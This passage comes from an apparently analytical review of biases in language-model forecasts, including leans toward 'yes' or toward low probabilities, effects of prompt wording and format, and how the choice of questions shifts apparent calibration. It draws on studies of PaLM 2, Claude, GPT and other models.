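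The most direct comparison so far suggests that a model's choice between "yes" and "no" is a poor guide to the percentages it writes. In tests by Li, He and Li, the same Qwen model leaned toward "no" in its token probabilities and slightly toward "yes" in its written percentages. Three of the twelve forecasting models, Solar-0-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Llama-2-70B, moved toward "yes" in the survey experiment, which fits a connection between word choice and forecasts. But three models are too few to establish a correlation, and a pooled average of 57% doesn't show how high each model's forecasts were.

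### Possible causes

One possible cause of the lean is training on human feedback, which can reward agreeable answers. If so, the lean should grow with that training. Tjuatja and colleagues tested Llama 2 models before and after chat training, which included human feedback. The shift toward "yes" fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points in the smallest model, but rose from −11.9 to 1.9 in the middle one and from 7.3 to 11.1 in the largest. The biggest shift, 18.5 points, was in Solar, a version of the largest model trained to follow instructions, apparently without human feedback, so human feedback can't be the whole explanation. Forecasting questions also give a model less to agree with, since asking whether Bitcoin will reach $40,000 doesn't imply that the questioner thinks it will.

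The choice of answer words may matter, because models give some words more probability than others regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2021 method that estimates this preference by giving the model an input with no content, then divides it out. Suppose a model gives "yes" 70% on an empty question and 60% on a real one. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability on the empty question, then rescaling so that the two sum to 1, turns the 60% into 39%. This subtracts the same constant from the log-odds of "yes" on every question, so it corrects a level error.

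This explanation applies most directly to token probabilities and the model's choice of words. When a model writes "60%", it doesn't have to produce the word "yes", though it may prefer some numbers to others. A fixed preference for one word also can't explain why Opus 4.7 went from 10% to 66% "yes" when only the form of the negation changed.

The question's content could explain high written percentages. A forecasting question describes one event, often with background on why it might happen, but usually gives no comparable description of how it might not. People also tend to write questions about events that are in the news. A model that gives too much weight to the description of the event would forecast too high even without a preference for "yes".

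Two changes to the prompt would help separate these causes. The first is to reverse the question but keep the background. If the description is raising the forecast, a model that gives 60% to Sinwar's departure should still give about 40% to his staying. A preference for agreeing would raise both numbers, so they would add up to more than 100%. The second change is to remove the background and ask again, which would show how much of the excess came from the description. If the forecasts were still too high, missing knowledge about how often such events happen would be a more likely cause.

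## A lean toward low probabilities

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a lean toward low probabilities in PaLM 2, a Google model. When asked for the probability of each event and of its opposite, the model gave answers whose averages added up to 86% instead of 100%. Yet its average forecast on the questions as originally worded was almost exactly right. Later evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker because it comes from a review of that model's worst forecasts.

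### PaLM 2 against a prediction market

The questions came from GleanGen, an internal market where more than 2,000 Google employees trade a play currency on whether events will happen by a deadline. Pratt and colleagues dropped the questions about Google and kept those on Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous topics. PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so they compared the model with the market on 1 August 2022, when the model and the traders had roughly the same news. On that date, 78 of the questions were open.

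The plainest prompt listed the event, its exact condition, the deadline and a short description, then ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a percentage. With this prompt, the model had a Brier score of 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334. Its lead was larger on a second set of questions (0.1062 against 0.1413). More elaborate prompts, based on methods that help human forecasters, all did worse than the plain one.

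Pratt and colleagues distrusted this result because prediction markets are usually accurate and the plain prompt did nothing to help the model reason. Most of the questions resolved "no", so they suspected that PaLM 2 scored well because it tended to give low probabilities. To check, they calculated one Brier score for the events that happened and another for those that didn't, then averaged the two. The market did better than PaLM 2 on this outcome-weighted score.

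| Forecaster | Events that happened | Events that didn't | Outcome-weighted score | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 | 0.1334 |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 | 0.1221 |

These scores also imply how many of the 78 questions resolved "yes". If q is the share that did, the market's scores give

0.2592q + 0.0901(1 − q) = 0.1334

so q is 0.256, or 20 questions. The scores for PaLM 2's various prompts give values between 24.5% and 25.7%. The model's average forecast with the plain prompt was 25.3%, which was about right for this set. The market's average was 32.8%, about 7 points too high. With only 78 questions, the share that resolves "yes" has a standard error of 5 points, so either forecaster could look different on another set.

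PaLM 2 must have been distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, because it scored much better than a constant low forecast would have. Always forecasting 25% would have scored 0.191, and always forecasting 0% would have scored 0.256. But PaLM 2's lead over the market is partly explained by its lower forecasts. Lowering every market price by 7 points would have improved the market's score to about 0.128, closing a little under half of the gap.

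The outcome-weighted score is also biased, because it gives the 20 events that happened as much total weight as the 58 that didn't. This favors forecasts suited to a world in which half of all events happen. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on either measure, while always answering 26%, the correct average, scores 0.19 on the ordinary one and 0.31 on the weighted one. The market's 7-point excess therefore helped it on the weighted score. The change in ranking shows that the winner depends on the mix of outcomes, but not that the market forecast these events better.

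### Asking about the opposite

The reversed questions give clearer evidence of bias. Pratt and colleagues reworded every event as its opposite, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". PaLM 2's average probability was 0.253 for the events and 0.604 for their opposites, a sum of 0.856. Sums other than 1 are common when a model answers each question separately, and Yuan and colleagues describe such inconsistency between related forecasts as "the rule rather than the exception". This sum was below 1, so PaLM 2 on average gave too little probability to whichever statement the prompt contained.

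Oddly, this bias doesn't appear in the original forecasts. Their average was right, while the average for the opposites was 60%, 14 points below the 74% that came true.

Two errors may have cancelled out in PaLM 2's forecasts. Subtracting the reversed forecasts from 1 gives an average of 39.7% for the original events. The midpoint between that and the original forecasts' average of 25.3% is 32.5%, almost the same as the market's 32.8%. PaLM 2 may therefore have overestimated these events about as much as the traders did, but a lean of about 7 points toward low numbers happened to bring its forecasts back to the right level.

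Alternatively, PaLM 2 may have had roughly the right base rate for such events but handled the word "not" badly. When converted back to the original events, the reversed forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1814. Correcting their average would lower that only to about 0.162, so they had other faults too. But answering random questions as if the "not" were absent can't explain these results. PaLM 2 would have had to do so on about 29% of the questions to produce this average, and the Brier score would then have been at least 0.24. Testing opposites worded without a negation, such as "stays below $40,000", would help distinguish the two explanations.

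The lean also depended on the prompt, since PaLM 2 gave higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale first. It is hard to tell whether newer models share this lean from studies that ignore the direction of the discrepancy, as the negation check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does.

### A review of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced BTF-2, a benchmark of 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. Models research the questions in a stored copy of the web that excludes later pages. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models tested, with a Brier score of 0.131.

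Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by Brier score and the worst 5% relative to a stronger system built by the research team's company, FutureSearch. They found significant reasoning errors in 24. In some, Opus reached a good forecast and then fell back on "a more conservative prior". In others, it explained why the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then gave a low probability to milder versions that would also have counted.

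FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, an article from May 2026, describes several cases from the review. In one, Opus had to estimate the probability that voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million ballots in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

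The calculation supported a probability above 25%, but not a very high one, because 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold. If estimates of this kind typically miss by 15%, the chance of passing 1.3 million is about 58%. No mayoral election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001, and FutureSearch's companion article, *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, attributes the same forecast to Opus's overreliance on that record rather than to a loss of confidence in its calculation.

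Another question was whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution for Gaza by the end of the year without a US veto. Opus identified how this could happen, through a US-sponsored resolution endorsing the American peace plan, and cited a precedent, but gave a probability of 8%. The Council adopted such a resolution on 17 November, with 13 votes in favour, none against and two abstentions.

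FutureSearch calls these forecasts underconfident, but they are not examples of hedging. Hedging would have raised a forecast of 8%, and it could not have moved a forecast across 50%, from 58% to 25%. The usual correction for hedging, multiplying the log-odds by √3, would have made both forecasts worse by lowering 8% to 1.4% and 25% to 13%.

Hedging and a lean toward low probabilities are easy to confuse when a study looks mainly at likely events, because both then make forecasts too low. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with prediction markets on outcomes that came true, many of which the markets already favoured. The models usually gave lower probabilities than the market. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts look more like hedging than a general lean toward low numbers. They were sometimes slightly above the market's when the price was between 50% and 60%, and they fell short of the market's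 most when the price was near 100%. Outcomes that didn't come true would be a better test, because hedging would put the models above the market on most of them, while a lean toward low numbers would put them below it.

### The full set of questions

Anyone who reviews the worst forecasts will find confident misses, even if the forecaster has no bias. Liptay and colleagues point out that a forecast of 20% can be excellent even though such events happen one time in five. When most questions resolve "no", most of the confident misses will be low forecasts for events that happened. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to 700 events and 90% to 100 others. 70 of the first group happen and 10 of the second don't, so there are seven low misses for every high one. The comparison with a stronger system doesn't remove this problem, because the ranking still depends on the outcomes.

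By that standard, the cases that FutureSearch and Liptay and colleagues describe include a surprising number of high misses:

| Event | Opus 4.6's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council adopts a ceasefire resolution | 8% | Yes |
| US or Venezuela confirms direct talks | 10% | Yes |
| New York election exceeds 1.3 million ballots | 25% | Yes |
| Brazil's lower house passes a recycling and waste bill | 30% | Yes |
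| Nigerian academics begin a new national strike | 72% | No |
| Argentine peso falls at least 8% | 85% | No |
| EU amends its Iran nuclear sanctions again | 95% | No |

These cases are illustrations, so the ratio does not estimate how often each error occurs. Even so, the article on underconfidence includes the peso forecast, which was far too high.

The results for the full benchmark limit how large a lean toward low numbers could be. Opus 4.6's reliability term was 0.005. The square of the gap between the average forecast and the base rate can't exceed that term, so the average forecast was within about 7 points of the 27% of questions that resolved "yes". Any lean was probably upward, since Liptay and colleagues write that the leading models' calibration curves "sag" below the diagonal, as those of human forecasters do on Metaculus and prediction markets.

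Other models clearly leaned toward high probabilities on nearly the same questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the 1,499 questions from which BTF-2 was later selected. Each model read a summary of web research and gave a probability. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved "yes".

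That excess of 8 to 13 points is close to the 12 points found in the study of twelve models and 31 questions, but it is based on nearly fifty times as many questions. The standard error of the share resolving "yes" is about 1 point, so chance can't explain the excess. FutureSearch reports that even its stronger system was slightly high, with an average forecast of 29.2% on BTF-2. The review of Opus 4.6 helps explain how individual forecasts come out too low, but the wider data don't suggest that forecasts usually do.

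### "Things don't happen"

FutureSearch compares the low misses to an old forecasting adage, "things don't happen", and mentions profitable Polymarket portfolios made up entirely of "no" bets. The adage fits most question sets, since "no" is the usual outcome. Pratt and colleagues suggest this is because a measurable question needs a precise condition, which events are less likely to satisfy. Deadlines also make "no" more likely. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would act within three months almost always resolved "no".

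Forecasters who know this can do better. FutureSearch reports that on BTF-3, the 2026 successor to BTF-2, most of Claude Opus 5's largest wins over other models were correctly sceptical forecasts on questions with deadlines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports similar evidence from a survey of prize-winning bot builders, in which 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

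Profits from "no" bets are a different kind of evidence because they show that "yes" was overpriced, which can be true of likely events as well as unlikely ones. On the 78 GleanGen questions, a contract paying 100 units if the event didn't happen would have cost an average of 67 units at the market's midpoint and returned an average of 74.

The adage is about how rarely the status quo changes, which is no reason to favour the word "no". Knowledge of base rates therefore can't explain why PaLM 2 gave events and their opposites probabilities that added up to less than 100%.

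A forecaster should also count the base rate only once. A base rate of 27% corresponds to odds of 0.37. Evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't raises the odds to 1.48, or 60%. If the forecaster then multiplies by 0.37 again because most such events don't happen, the forecast falls to 35%. Falling back on a conservative prior makes the same mistake if the calculation already included that prior. Otherwise, lowering the forecast is reasonable. Opus's turnout estimate for New York hadn't used the record since 2001, so it made sense to adjust the estimate somewhat for that record.

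How much to adjust depends on whether the conditions that produced the past record still hold. FutureSearch notes that earlier mayoral elections in New York had been uncompetitive and that the closed primary excluded about 1.4 million voters. In 2025 an independent candidate tried to win over those voters, so past turnout was a poor basis for a forecast.

Relying on history can also push forecasts too high. Opus gave a 95% chance that the EU would amend its Iran nuclear sanctions again before the end of 2025, because it had done so in February, April, July and September. But the September package was a comprehensive overhaul tied to an October deadline, and it removed the main reason for further changes. Following the adage would have improved this forecast.

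## How the wording and format of the prompt move the estimate

Pratt and colleagues found that PaLM 2 leaned toward low numbers, yet two versions of it were among the twelve models whose pooled forecasts Schoenegger and colleagues found too high. The two studies used very different prompts. In the plain prompt from Pratt and colleagues, the model only had to complete a sentence with a percentage. Schoenegger and colleagues told each model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to write out reasons for and against, with comparisons to similar events, before giving a number.

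Comparing these two studies is the closest thing to a natural experiment on prompts, but too much else differed between them to isolate the prompt's effect. Pratt and colleagues used questions from Google's internal market in August 2022, 26% of which resolved "yes". They used a version of PaLM 2 with training data up to July 2022 and averaged eight nearly deterministic answers. Schoenegger and colleagues used questions from Metaculus in late 2023, 45% of which resolved "yes". They used one version of PaLM 2 through the website Poe and another in Google's chatbot Bard, which could search the internet, both at default settings.

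PaLM 2 may not even have leaned high in the second study. The 57% average covers all twelve models, and the two PaLM 2 versions supplied at most 186 of the 1,007 forecasts. If both had averaged 25%, an average of 65% from the other ten models would have been enough to bring the overall average to 57%. The published calibration figure for the Poe version (0.068) is consistent with any average forecast between about 19% and 71%, so it doesn't show whether that version leaned high.

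### Reasons before the number

Pratt and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test in which they gave PaLM 2 each event twice, once with the plain prompt and once with an instruction to write a rationale before answering. The probabilities were consistently higher with the rationale, though the paper doesn't give averages.

Their strategy prompts, based on methods that help human forecasters, show how large such a change can be. The table gives each prompt's Brier score separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The percentage in brackets is the constant forecast that would give the same score.

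| Prompt | Final request | Events that happened | Events that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Number | 0.341 (42%) | 0.050 (22%) |
| Superforecaster persona | Number | 0.333 (42%) | 0.086 (29%) |
| Base rates | Number | 0.455 (33%) | 0.053 (23%) |
| Both sides | Number | 0.341 (42%) | 0.091 (30%) |
| News headlines | Explanation and probability | 0.335 (42%) | 0.055 (23%) |
| Breakdown into steps | Rationale, then probability | 0.238 (51%) | 0.173 (42%) |
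| Crowd of experts | Rationale, then probability | 0.218 (53%) | 0.154 (39%) |

With the breakdown and crowd prompts, scores improved on the events that happened and got much worse on those that didn't, as they would if forecasts had risen. Weighting the bracketed figures by the number of events suggests average forecasts of about 44% with the breakdown prompt and 43% with the crowd prompt. The same method gives 27% for the plain prompt, whose actual average was 25%. Only 26% of the events happened, so changing the prompt moved the average forecast from about right to roughly 17 points too high. This excess is well above the 12 points that Schoenegger and colleagues called acquiescence bias.

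The forecasts were also less informative with the breakdown prompt. The bracketed figures for events that happened and events that didn't are 9 or 10 points apart, compared with 20 with the plain prompt.

The rationale may not be the only cause, because both prompts had other features that could raise a forecast. The breakdown prompt had the model first list sequences of events that could lead to each outcome, but the final request mentioned only those leading to the event. The crowd prompt had the model play an expert and give two probabilities, first that the event would ever happen and then that it would happen by the deadline. The first number is usually higher and could have raised the second. The news prompt also asked for an explanation, but its scores were almost the same as the plain prompt's.

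The persona alone seems to matter less. Pratt and colleagues took its wording from an earlier paper by members of the other team, and it closely resembles the persona in the twelve-model study. When they put it before the plain prompt, which still asked for only a number, the score on events that happened barely changed. The score on events that didn't happen got worse, but by much less than with the breakdown and crowd prompts.

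With the plain prompt, PaLM 2's probabilities for events and their opposites added up to 86%. No one has repeated that test with a prompt that asks for a rationale first. If the rationale raised both probabilities by 15 points, the total would be 116%, and the model would look acquiescent. If it raised only the forecasts for the original events, a better explanation than acquiescence would be that describing how something might happen makes it seem more likely.

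### Thirty-eight prompts on newer models

Newer models don't show the same effect. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared a control prompt with 37 variations. They used 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024 and four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%, and most variations added one instruction. These are some of the results, averaged over the four models:

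| Added instruction | Mean forecast | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.3% | 13.4 | – |
| Think in frequencies | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | 45.3% | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 |
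| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, then choose | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average forecast by about 2 points, whereas a rationale had raised PaLM 2's average. Step-by-step reasoning and the persona both moved forecasts away from 50%. The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect, which fits Nel's finding that models were overconfident on KalshiBench despite an instruction to be calibrated.

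In the main analysis, which accounts for differences between questions and models, only the last two prompts in the table had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt told models to start with a prior probability and update it on specific information. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated this procedure without doing the calculation. Step-by-step reasoning didn't make the score worse, even though it moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as the propose-and-choose prompt did, so extreme forecasts alone can't explain the worse scores.

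The paper seems to correct its p-values for the number of prompts twice, because the ones it labels as uncorrected appear to be corrected already. Correcting them once leads to the same conclusion. A simpler analysis also found small improvements from thinking in frequencies, starting from the base rate and stating a general principle first. But it treated the roughly 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, although they came from only 100 questions.

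A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The prompts included combinations of the more promising instructions, prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and the long superforecaster persona from the twelve-model study. None significantly improved accuracy, and one written by human superforecasters made it worse by 0.023. With this prompt, the model had to give the odds of the event, then new odds assuming each of several related statements was true, and finally overall odds.

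However, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a prompt changes a model's lean. Removing a constant 5-point error from every forecast would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025, and the standard errors in this study were about 0.005. The mean forecasts are more informative. They ranged from 42.7% to 47.9% in the first experiment. In the second, the prompt combining base rates and frequencies averaged 38.4%, while the superforecasters' odds prompt averaged 50%. Wording can therefore shift the mean forecast by more than 10 points, although the prompts at the extremes were elaborate. But OptimismBench, covered below with the effects of training, found that the direction of error stayed the same when the prompt changed.

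The models' forecasts on these questions were probably too high to begin with. In the first experiment, forecasts averaged 44.2% with the ten prompts that had the best estimated effect on accuracy, and 46.6% with the ten worst. Instructions about base rates may have helped mainly by lowering the forecasts. If so, they could reduce accuracy on a set of questions where most events happen.

### Confidence after an answer

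In many studies of overconfidence, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in the answer. Answering first may itself raise that confidence.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this by separating the confidence estimate from the answers. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, one prompt lists ten questions and asks only how many the model can answer correctly, and a second prompt then asks for the answers. The closest comparison is a quiz prompt, in which the model answers the ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.

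Separating the steps reduced the average ECE for all three models on nine sets of science questions, which ranged from high-school to expert level. The average fell from 0.247 to 0.145 for Llama-3-70B, from 0.387 to 0.138 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.179 to 0.132 for GPT-4o. The paper's table swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, so the 58% reduction the paper reports for GPT-4o relative to ordinary prompting is Claude's, and GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

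The gains were largest on hard questions. On expert-level physics, where Claude got about a quarter of the answers right, its ECE fell from 0.650 to 0.167. But on college biology, where it got about 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.079 to 0.171, an error that must be mostly underconfidence at that accuracy.

The method does more than lower every estimate by the same amount, as two sets of 100 open-ended questions show. GPT-4o got 74% right on the easier set and 36% on the harder one. When it answered first, it estimated 78% on both. When it only read the questions, it estimated 75% and 25%. The second figure is 11 points too low, but the estimates now reflected the difference in difficulty. (The ECE of 0.06 that the paper gives for the harder set can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

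These estimates describe a group of questions, so they can't show which of the ten answers is likely to be wrong. They also don't show why answering raises confidence. Confidence may rise because the answer is the model's own, or because the model rates any answer in its context as plausible.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) provides evidence for both. Its main experiment used multiple-choice questions and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers placed each of the four options in the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. On average, models were more confident when the option appeared as their own reply. The difference was 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true", 18 points as a written percentage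 and 27 points on a scale of words from "very low" to "very high".

The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" matches the last of these, apart from rounding. It is an average over six models, in percentage points. On the word scale, the difference was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

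"Own" means only that the researchers attributed the answer to the model in the conversation. They did this with all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of these answers. The result therefore shows an effect of attribution, separate from any good reason a model might have to trust an answer it worked out itself. The percentage question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the difference.

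The models were still overconfident when the prompt presented the answer as the user's. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 198% to 315% when the answers were attributed to the model and 135% to 243% when they were attributed to the user. The remaining excess resembles acquiescence, since the models gave too much probability to whichever option the prompt proposed.

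The response scale and the wording of the confidence request also matter. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally got worse when models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing from a set of confidence ranges. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for confidence made stated confidence less stable than rewording the request for an answer did (0.913 against 0.986 on the paper's stability measure). The changes to the confidence request included using different number ranges and replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability".

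*Look It Up* (2025) gives a more reassuring result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Scores from two similar requests for a confidence between 0 and 1 correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions. But correlation doesn't measure differences in level, so it would have been perfect if the only difference were that one wording raised every score by 0.1.

### Can the format explain why studies disagree?

These results suggest that the prompt's format may explain why some studies report overconfidence and others report hedging. Models may be overconfident when they answer first and then rate the answer, but hedge when asked directly for the probability of an event. This is still a hypothesis, because no published study seems to have compared the two formats on the same forecasts.

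For a yes-or-no question, the formats elicit the same information, so a consistent model would make the same errors in each. Any difference would have to come from how the model responds to the format, for example by becoming more confident after it has given an answer.

Some evidence is consistent with a link between response format and whether models are overconfident or hedge. Most findings of overconfidence in question answering come from studies that asked models for an answer and their confidence in it. The models Nel tested on KalshiBench were also overconfident, and they chose "yes" or "no" before giving a number. By contrast, the systems that Halawi et al. and Alur et al. described as hedging gave event probabilities directly.

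There are exceptions in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, where it had to give an answer as well as a confidence. GPT-5.1 gave event probabilities directly, but making them more extreme by multiplying their log-odds by √3 made its forecasts worse. The studies also differ in their use of news searches and averaging.

KalshiBench comes closest to comparing the formats, though unintentionally, because some models apparently gave their confidence in their own answer instead of the probability of "yes". The prompt could be read either way, since it asked for the probability of "yes" but explained calibration as being correct 70% of the time when 70% confident. If every model had given the probability of "yes", nearly every "no" answer would have come with a number below 50. The share of "no" answers with a number below 50 was at most 93% for Claude Opus 4.5,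 51% for Qwen3-235B, 33% for Kimi-K2, 21% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and under 1% for GPT-5.2.

This can't test the hypothesis, because the models chose their own interpretation and may have chosen differently on easy and hard questions.

Two other forecasting studies use related prompts but don't fill the gap. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* asked for an event probability in one condition and a yes-or-no answer in the other. But it measured the first by the number the model wrote and the second by token probabilities, so the format and the measure changed together. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) asked for an event's probability and then for the model's confidence in that probability, which is a different quantity because a forecaster can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

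A proper test would give the same model the same forecasting questions in both formats, in separate conversations and with the same news. It would also have to state which event each number refers to. A third version could attribute the "yes" or "no" to the user, to separate the effect of the model having given the answer itself from the effect of seeing an answer.

The evidence so far supports only half of the hypothesis. Removing the answer, or attributing it to someone else, reduces overconfidence in question answering, but no experiment shows that asking directly for an event's probability causes hedging. GPT-4o was underconfident when it estimated 25% on questions it answered correctly 36% of the time, but its estimate was further from 50% than its accuracy was. This is a level error, so extremizing would make it worse by moving the estimate even further from 50%.

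## How the choice of questions changes the apparent error

A forecaster can look biased toward "yes" on one set of questions and toward "no" on another without changing at all. Suppose its forecasts average 45% for events that go on to happen and 18% for events that don't, which is consistent with PaLM 2's published scores. Its apparent lean then depends on how many of the questions resolve "yes":

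| Questions resolving "yes" | Average forecast | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 11 points too high |
| 25% | 24.8% | almost none |
| 50% | 31.5% | 18 points too low |

This happens because the forecaster can only partly tell events that will happen from events that won't. Its average forecast would be only 27 points higher on a set where every event happens than on a set where none do.

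### Where PaLM 2 and the market change places

The mix of outcomes can also decide which of two forecasters wins. PaLM 2 with the plain prompt and Google's internal market each have one Brier score for events that happened and another for events that didn't. If q is the share of questions that resolve "yes", PaLM 2's overall score (left) equals the market's (right) when

0.3407q + 0.0503(1 − q) = 0.2592q + 0.0901(1 − q)

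PaLM 2 and the market score equally when q = 0.0398/0.1213, or about 33%. PaLM 2 scores better than the market only when the share of "yes" questions is lower than that. Its disadvantage relative to the market on each "yes" question is about twice its advantage on each "no" question.

PaLM 2 scored better than the market on its 78 questions because only about 26% of them resolved "yes". In the full validation set from which Pratt and colleagues took the questions, 40% did (140 of 351). If PaLM 2 and the market had each kept the same average scores on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, the market would have scored better on the full validation set, with 0.158 against PaLM 2's 0.166. In the test set, where 35% resolved "yes", the market would have been ahead by only 0.002.

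The crossover point is imprecise because the scores for events that happened come from only about 20 questions. Halving PaLM 2's disadvantage on those questions would move the crossover to 49%. The calculation also assumes that the added questions are as hard as the original ones.

### Why "no" is so common

Most questions resolve "no", partly because they set precise conditions and deadlines, and partly because platforms split single events into several questions. An election with ten candidates can become ten yes-or-no questions, nine of which must resolve "no". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excludes such groups from its Polymarket sample because they would distort its calibration analysis. Groups of price thresholds have a similar effect. In May 2026, for example, Polymarket offered separate bets on Bitcoin reaching levels from under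 $30,000 to over $150,000.

The proportion of questions that resolve "no" also depends on when researchers collect them. A question about whether a company will get a new chief executive by December closes as soon as the company names one, but otherwise stays open until the deadline. Questions that resolve "no" therefore stay open longer and are overrepresented among the questions open on a given date. This probably explains part of the difference between 26% and 40% in Pratt and colleagues' data.

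Keeping only questions that have already resolved can have the opposite effect. A question with a deadline next year can be in the sample today only if it resolved early, which usually means it resolved "yes".

The share of questions that resolved yes varies even among three samples from Polymarket. It was 11% among 126 questions in the benchmark ForecastBench and 17% among the 3,427 markets in *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.216 on the later questions, which implies a share of about 32%. If a forecaster always answered 25%, their estimates would look too high on the first two samples and too low on the third.

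### The side effect of balancing

Ye and colleagues chose 106 markets that resolved "yes" and 110 that resolved "no", so that always answering "no" would not score well. This works, but it makes a calibrated forecaster look biased toward low probabilities.

In the original pool, the odds of "yes" were 576 to 2,851, or about 0.20. In the balanced set they are 0.96, 4.8 times as high. If the selected markets are otherwise typical, the odds of "yes" rise by this factor at every forecast level. Events that a forecaster correctly put at 30% in the original pool would then happen 67% of the time in the balanced set. On the log-odds line, this is a level error of b = +1.56, far larger than any lean that studies have found in a language model.

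The choice of markets may also have created a slope error. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where Reddit posts from before the outcome contained strong evidence, and they gave higher scores to evidence for the side that eventually won. Questions where the evidence favored the losing side would then be too rare, so a forecaster who weighed the evidence correctly would look too cautious.

Selecting questions by market price avoids using the outcome but can still distort the slope. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* balances its sample so that roughly half the markets have prices between 30% and 70%. If a model gives 90% to an event that a better-informed market prices at 50%, the market will usually be closer to the true probability. A sample with many mid-range prices therefore makes the model look overconfident, and one with mostly near-certain prices makes it look hedged.

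### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal between hard and easy questions. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On the easy sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, all the models were underconfident except Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest.

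Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. A typical question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess their age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability for any guess, so researchers can measure the model's error without waiting for outcomes.

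When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest version and underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues measured it for each model by fitting a line that relates overconfidence to difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best achievable probability. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as it should when the task gets harder, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all.

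| Model | Average confidence | Average actual probability | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

The five reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six chat models. o3's average confidence matched the average probability almost exactly, but it would still have appeared overconfident on a test of only hard questions. The 9-point overconfidence across all the question sets also depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

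### How noise produces the same pattern

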